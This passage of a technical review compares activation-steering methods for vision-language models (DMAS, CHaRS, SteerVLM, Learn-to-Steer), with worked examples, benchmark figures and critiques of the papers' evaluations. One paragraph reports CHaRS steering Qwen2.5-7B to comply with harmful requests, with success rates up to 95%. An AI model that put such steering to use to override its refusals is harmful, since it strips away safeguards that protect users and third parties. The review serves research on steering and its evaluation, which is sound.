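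DMAS stores each vector with a key $\kappa_k$, the average sentence embedding of the cluster's questions. (A separate small model computes these embeddings, giving similar lists of numbers to sentences with similar meanings.) For a new question $T$ with embedding $E(T)$, it retrieves the vector with the closest key:

$$\hat{k} = \arg\max_k\ \cos\big(E(T),\ \kappa_k\big)$$

Suppose someone asks "How many cups are on the table?" and the embedding is (0.6, 0.8). The numbers and cluster names here are invented.

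| Cluster | Key | Cosine with the question | Stored vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it there? | (1, 0) | 0.60 | (2, 0) |
| How many? | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.96 | (1, 2) |
| What colour? | (0, 1) | 0.80 | (3, −1) |
| Where is it? | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.28 | (0, 1) |

The counting key is closest, so DMAS retrieves (1, 2). At a strength of 2, this vector changes a head's output from (3, 1) to (5, 5). DMAS doesn't use the picture to choose the vector, so the same question about an empty table would get the same one. The choice can also change abruptly. If the question were about red cups and its embedding moved to (0.45, 0.89), the counting and colour keys would be about equally close, and a slight rewording could replace (1, 2) with (3, −1).

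### The visual vector and the choice of heads

DMAS also adds a visual perception vector, which is the same for every input. An object detector lists the objects in an image, and the model processes the image with a sentence naming them. The model then processes a noisy copy of the image with a sentence naming the same number of absent objects. The vector is built from the contrast between these two inputs. Because they differ in caption as well as image, the "visual" vector probably also encodes some information about truthfulness.

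For each of the two vectors, DMAS changes only the $K$ heads with the largest activation differences:

$$a \leftarrow a + \alpha M_f D_{\hat{k}} + \beta M_v D_v$$

Here $a$ stands for the outputs of all the heads, $D_v$ is the visual vector, and the masks $M_f$ and $M_v$ are 1 for the chosen heads and 0 elsewhere. Yin and colleagues searched values of $K$ from 32 to 1,024, the total number of heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B.

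Yin and colleagues justify this design with two findings. One is that truthfulness and visual perception mostly use different heads. In LLaVA-1.5, the largest truthfulness differences were mainly in layer 30 and the largest perception differences in layer 31. But these are neighbouring layers at the end of the model, where activations are often large anyway. Ranking heads by these differences, like ranking them by probe accuracy, doesn't show which heads the model uses.

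The other finding is that truthfulness vectors differ between the four clusters, which occupy separate regions in a t-SNE plot. Some of that separation may come from the answer format. AMBER's answers are "yes" or "no", SEED's are options from a list, and the activations come from the last token of the answer. Clusters with different mixtures of the two formats would have different vectors even if truthfulness were represented the same way in each.

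### How much the selection adds

To test the selection, Yin and colleagues combined the truthfulness vectors into one and used it for every question. They compared this with selecting a vector for each question, using the existence, count, position and colour parts of MME. Selecting a vector scored higher on all four parts for both LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL. The combined vector lowered Qwen-VL's position score below its score without steering.

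This is direct evidence for selection, but the test is small. Each part has 60 questions, two per image, and the score adds accuracy to the share of images with both answers right. One wrong answer therefore lowers the score by 5 points out of 200. Yin and colleagues also compared two to five clusters on MME, using four kinds of question, and chose four clusters because that number worked best.

Another experiment replaced the stored questions with questions from POPE, which ask only whether an object is present. The table gives the scores for LLaVA-1.5.

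| Stored questions | Existence | Count | Position | Colour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 190.0 | 153.3 | 113.3 | 148.3 | 605.0 |
| POPE | 195.0 | 158.3 | 123.3 | 153.3 | 630.0 |
| AMBER and SEED | 195.0 | 158.3 | 133.3 | 173.3 | 660.0 |

The POPE database gives 25 of the 55 points gained. The more varied questions add the other 30, all on position and colour. Selection, if it works, should produce this pattern, but a single vector built from varied questions might also beat one built from POPE. Yin and colleagues report a larger gain of 94.66 points in their main results because they compare against an unsteered score of 565.3. The DMAS scores come from always choosing the most probable next word, and the unsteered model scores 605.0 under that rule.

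The other main tests provide little evidence about selection. If CHAIR was run with one instruction for every image, as is normal, DMAS retrieved the same vector each time, and fixed vectors produced its reduction in captions with an invented object from 51.0% to 30.8%. VTI scored 35.8% in the same comparison, but this and the unsteered score match the figures Liu and colleagues published, so they probably don't come from a new run under the same conditions. The results also omit recall and caption length.

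POPE questions differ only in the object they name, so most of them probably match the same key. On POPE's adversarial questions about images from GQA, LLaVA-1.5 had an accuracy of 75.1% without steering and 81.4% with only the fixed visual vector. Adding the retrieved vector raised it to 81.7%.

Some of the larger gains on other benchmarks are hard to interpret. On MMVP, which asks two-option questions about easily confused images, LLaVA-1.5 rose from 30.3% to 54.3%. If these figures count individual questions, as they seem to, guessing would score 50%. In that case, the unsteered model must have had some other problem, perhaps with the answer format, and the steered model is barely better than chance. AMBER accuracy rose from 67.4% to 81.9%, but AMBER also supplied questions for the database.

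DMAS seems to avoid the loss of general ability that other groups found with VTI. LLaVA-1.5's MM-Vet score rose from 38.9 to 39.3 and Qwen-VL's from 32.9 to 34.4. The benefits are smaller on newer models. The share of captions with an invented object fell from 47.4% to 43.2% on Qwen2.5-VL and from 28.4% to 26.4% on InternVL3.

### Blending vectors instead of choosing one

In *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering*, Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026) introduce CHaRS, which avoids the abrupt change between neighbouring clusters by blending their vectors smoothly. They tested it on text-only language models and on FLUX.1, which generates images, but not on models that read images.

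CHaRS starts with two sets of activations, such as those for toxic and neutral text, and divides each set into clusters with K-means. It then matches the clusters by optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to move weight from one set of points to another. Here the cost of a move is the squared distance. The result is a number $P_{ij}$ for each pair, the amount of weight that goes from source centre $a_i$ to target centre $b_j$. This doesn't require paired examples. For a new activation $x$, the steering vector is

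$$v(x) = \sum_{i,j} \frac{P_{ij}\, k(x, a_i)}{\sum_{p,q} P_{pq}\, k(x, a_p)}\,(b_j - a_i), \qquad k(x, a) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x - a\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The function $k$ gives more weight to nearby source centres, and $\sigma$ controls how quickly that weight falls with distance.

Suppose two equally large source clusters have centres (0, 0) and (4, 0), and the target centres are (0, 2) and (6, 0). Matching them in that order gives a squared distance of 4 for each pair, while the crossed matching gives 36 and 20, so optimal transport selects the first matching. The two vectors are then (0, 2) and (2, 0). Abdullaev and colleagues base $\sigma$ on the median squared distance from $x$ to the source centres, and here $\sigma^2$ equals that median.

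| Activation | Nearest cluster's vector | Weights | Blended vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 2) | 0.73 and 0.27 | (0.54, 1.46) |
| (1, 0) | (0, 2) | 0.69 and 0.31 | (0.62, 1.38) |
| (2, 0) | Tie | 0.50 and 0.50 | (1, 1) |
| (3, 0) | (2, 0) | 0.31 and 0.69 | (1.38, 0.62) |

The blend changes gradually as the activation moves between clusters, whereas using only the nearest cluster's vector would cause a sudden switch. Even an activation exactly on one centre gets 27% of the other cluster's vector. With this choice of $\sigma$, a centre at zero distance counts only 1.65 times as much as an equally weighted one at the median distance. The vectors for different inputs therefore differ less than the clusters' own vectors do.

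On Llama 3 8B, CHaRS reduced toxicity more than Linear-AcT, which applies the same linear map to every activation. A language model judged 14.6% of continuations toxic without steering, 7.7% with Linear-AcT and 4.8% with CHaRS. On Gemma 2 2B the figures were 10.8%, 4.6% and 3.6%, but the margins of error are too wide to tell the two methods apart. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by about one point on Llama and 2.3 points on Gemma.

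A second experiment steers the other way, to make models comply with harmful requests. On Qwen2.5-7B, a single mean difference succeeded on 91.3% of 104 requests. With five clusters, success was 95.2% when optimal transport matched source clusters to targets, 76.9% when each source cluster used its nearest target, and 42.3% when every source cluster spread its weight evenly over all the targets. Dividing a concept into clusters can thus work worse than using a single vector if the method matches them badly. Optimal transport's improvement over the single vector is only four requests, and success did not change consistently with the number of clusters. Abdullaev and colleagues appear to have chosen the best number of clusters on the same requests they used to report results.

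### SteerVLM: a module that reads the wanted behaviour

DMAS and CHaRS both need new examples for each new behaviour. *SteerVLM* (Sivakumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a module that takes two short prompts, one describing the target behaviour, such as "Volunteering feels fulfilling", and one describing its converse, such as "Volunteering feels like an obligation".

The module acts in every layer of the language model, between the attention part and the MLP, and uses the same weights each time. For each token it receives four activations:

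- $x$, the current activation after attention;
- $u$, the activation the token would have at this layer without any steering;
- $p_{+}$, the activation of the target prompt;
- $p_{-}$, the activation of the converse prompt.

The part that Sivakumar and colleagues call the Steerer compresses these activations to an eighth of their length. It combines them through two attention steps, in which each token can draw only on its own four activations, and expands the result to full length. A second part, the gate, then computes a number between 0 and 1 for every dimension of that result:

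$$s = S(x, u, p_{+}, p_{-}), \qquad x \leftarrow x + \lambda\, g(s, p_{+}, p_{-}) \odot s$$

$S$ is the Steerer, $g$ is the gate and $\lambda$ is the steering strength. The symbol $\odot$ multiplies two vectors element by element. If $s$ is (4, −2, 3) and the gate is (0.9, 0.5, 0.1), the correction is (3.6, −1, 0.3). A gate with a single value of 0.5 would give (2, −1, 1.5), which is shorter than $s$ but points the same way. A gate with a separate value for each dimension can also change the direction.

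The correction can differ from token to token, even with the same two prompts, because $x$ and $u$ do. Learn-to-Steer instead computes one vector and uses it for the whole answer.

Sivakumar and colleagues built a training dataset called VNIA with 61,391 photographs and 463 prompts. They generated the contrasting pairs with GPT-4o and filtered them by hand. They then matched prompts with loosely related images and used Qwen2.5-VL-72B to write a description or short story that implied the target belief without stating it. The module learns to make those texts more probable, while the multimodal model's weights stay unchanged.

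### Results on tone and hallucination

Sivakumar and colleagues tested SteerVLM on LLaVA-1.5-7B with five prompt pairs that were not in its training data, using 20 examples of each. A judge model marked every answer on ten pass-or-fail criteria. SteerVLM averaged 0.71. Mean steering, the best competitor, averaged 0.57, even though its vectors were built from 150 examples of each pair. In a blind comparison on two of the pairs, people rated SteerVLM 7.1 out of 10 and mean steering 6.2.

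The scale exaggerates how well all the methods steer. Six of the ten criteria reward qualities like clarity, caution and not mentioning the opposite belief, so an accurate caption with no trace of the target belief could score 0.6. The competitors scored 0.47 to 0.57, so they may have hardly steered at all, and the comparison gives no score for an unsteered model. The instructions for writing the training texts also asked for words like "possibly" and prohibited stating the belief, and the judge rewards both. SteerVLM probably leads partly because it learned that style.

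On a larger set of 384 examples, the full module scored 0.78 and a written instruction to the model scored 0.57. Replacing the separate gate values with one shared value lowered the module's score to 0.59, so adjusting each dimension separately seems to matter. Leaving out the unsteered activation lowered the score to 0.69. Without any gate the score was 0, which suggests that training failed altogether.

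To reduce hallucination, Sivakumar and colleagues wrote prompts such as "describes only visible elements" and "describes elements not present", without training the module further. Accuracy on POPE questions rose from 84.5% to 86.4% and F1 from 85.5% to 86.8%. If half the correct answers are "yes", these scores imply that the model wrongly affirmed about 17% of absent objects, down from 22%, while its recall fell from about 91% to 89%.

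Mean steering scored 56.2% in this test, with an F1 of 69.5%. Those figures imply that the model answered "yes" to more than 90% of the questions, so that baseline was probably set up incorrectly. Plain subtraction of the two prompts' activations at each layer is a more useful baseline. It needs no training and reached 84.9%, 1.5 points below the trained module.

### Someone still has to name the behaviour

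SteerVLM adapts the correction to the input, but the user still has to choose the target behavior. For the earlier request to build a bomb, the user can supply a prompt pair about refusing dangerous requests, and the module can adjust the correction to each image and each word. But the module cannot determine that the question about saving on taxes calls for a different pair, about recommending an expert. Someone has to make that choice for every request, whereas prompt-to-steer gets the same information from the benchmark's category labels.

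DMAS sets the steering target when it builds the database. All four of its vectors steer the model toward the correct answer, and the question determines only which version to use.

In CHaRS, the target comes from the second set of examples. If that set contained both refusals and referrals, different requests could move towards different kinds of answer. But CHaRS matches clusters by distance, so a cluster of tax questions would move towards referrals only if those happened to be the closer match. Learn-to-Steer is the only one of the four that is trained on which kind of answer suits which request.

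### What each design demands

| Method | Needed in advance | New trained weights | Extra work in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn-to-Steer | Labelled requests and a contrast pair for each kind | About 0.8 million | One pass through a small network per request |
| DMAS | Questions with known answers | None | One sentence embedding per request |
| CHaRS | Unpaired examples of two behaviours | None | A weighted sum for each token |
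| SteerVLM | 61,391 images with written answers | About 10 million | A second, unsteered pass through the model |

SteerVLM is by far the slowest method because it needs a second pass. In a timing test, it raised GPU time from 137 to 372 milliseconds and nearly doubled the number of arithmetic operations. Shi and colleagues attribute overhead to Learn-to-Steer, but overhead is a much bigger problem for SteerVLM. CHaRS took 5.34 seconds to process 100 harmless prompts, compared with 5.31 for a fixed vector. DMAS adds only a small delay and needs few examples. When it used a quarter of its stored data, LLaVA-1.5's total MME score fell by 5 points, the equivalent of one question.

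All these methods produce a vector even for an input unlike any in the data used to build them. A request to translate a menu might have a cosine similarity of only 0.2 with DMAS's closest key, and DMAS would still add that cluster's vector at full strength. Requiring a minimum similarity would be an easy fix. In CHaRS the weights always add up to 1, so an activation far from every cluster gets roughly the average vector. SteerVLM works with new prompt pairs and with rewording, but less well with negative targets, such as not enjoying detailed stories. Sivakumar and colleagues did not test it on harmful requests.

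None of the three papers compares its method with Learn-to-Steer, and Parekh and colleagues don't use any of the three as a baseline. Scores from separate papers can't rank the methods either, because the unsteered model scored differently in each test. On POPE, LLaVA-1.5 averages 86.8% with DMAS (81.4% unsteered), 86.4% with SteerVLM (84.5% unsteered) and 83.6% with Learn-to-Steer (80.4% unsteered).

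The Learn-to-Steer experiments lack a simple baseline that stores a few averages and uses a rule to choose among them. DMAS is almost exactly that baseline, so a comparison with it would be especially useful. In MM-SafetyBench, the sensitive phrase is in the image, so a key based on the question alone could not reliably distinguish a request about fraud from one about savings. The DMAS database would have to use the model's own activations as keys instead, since Learn-to-Steer also uses these activations for its predictions.
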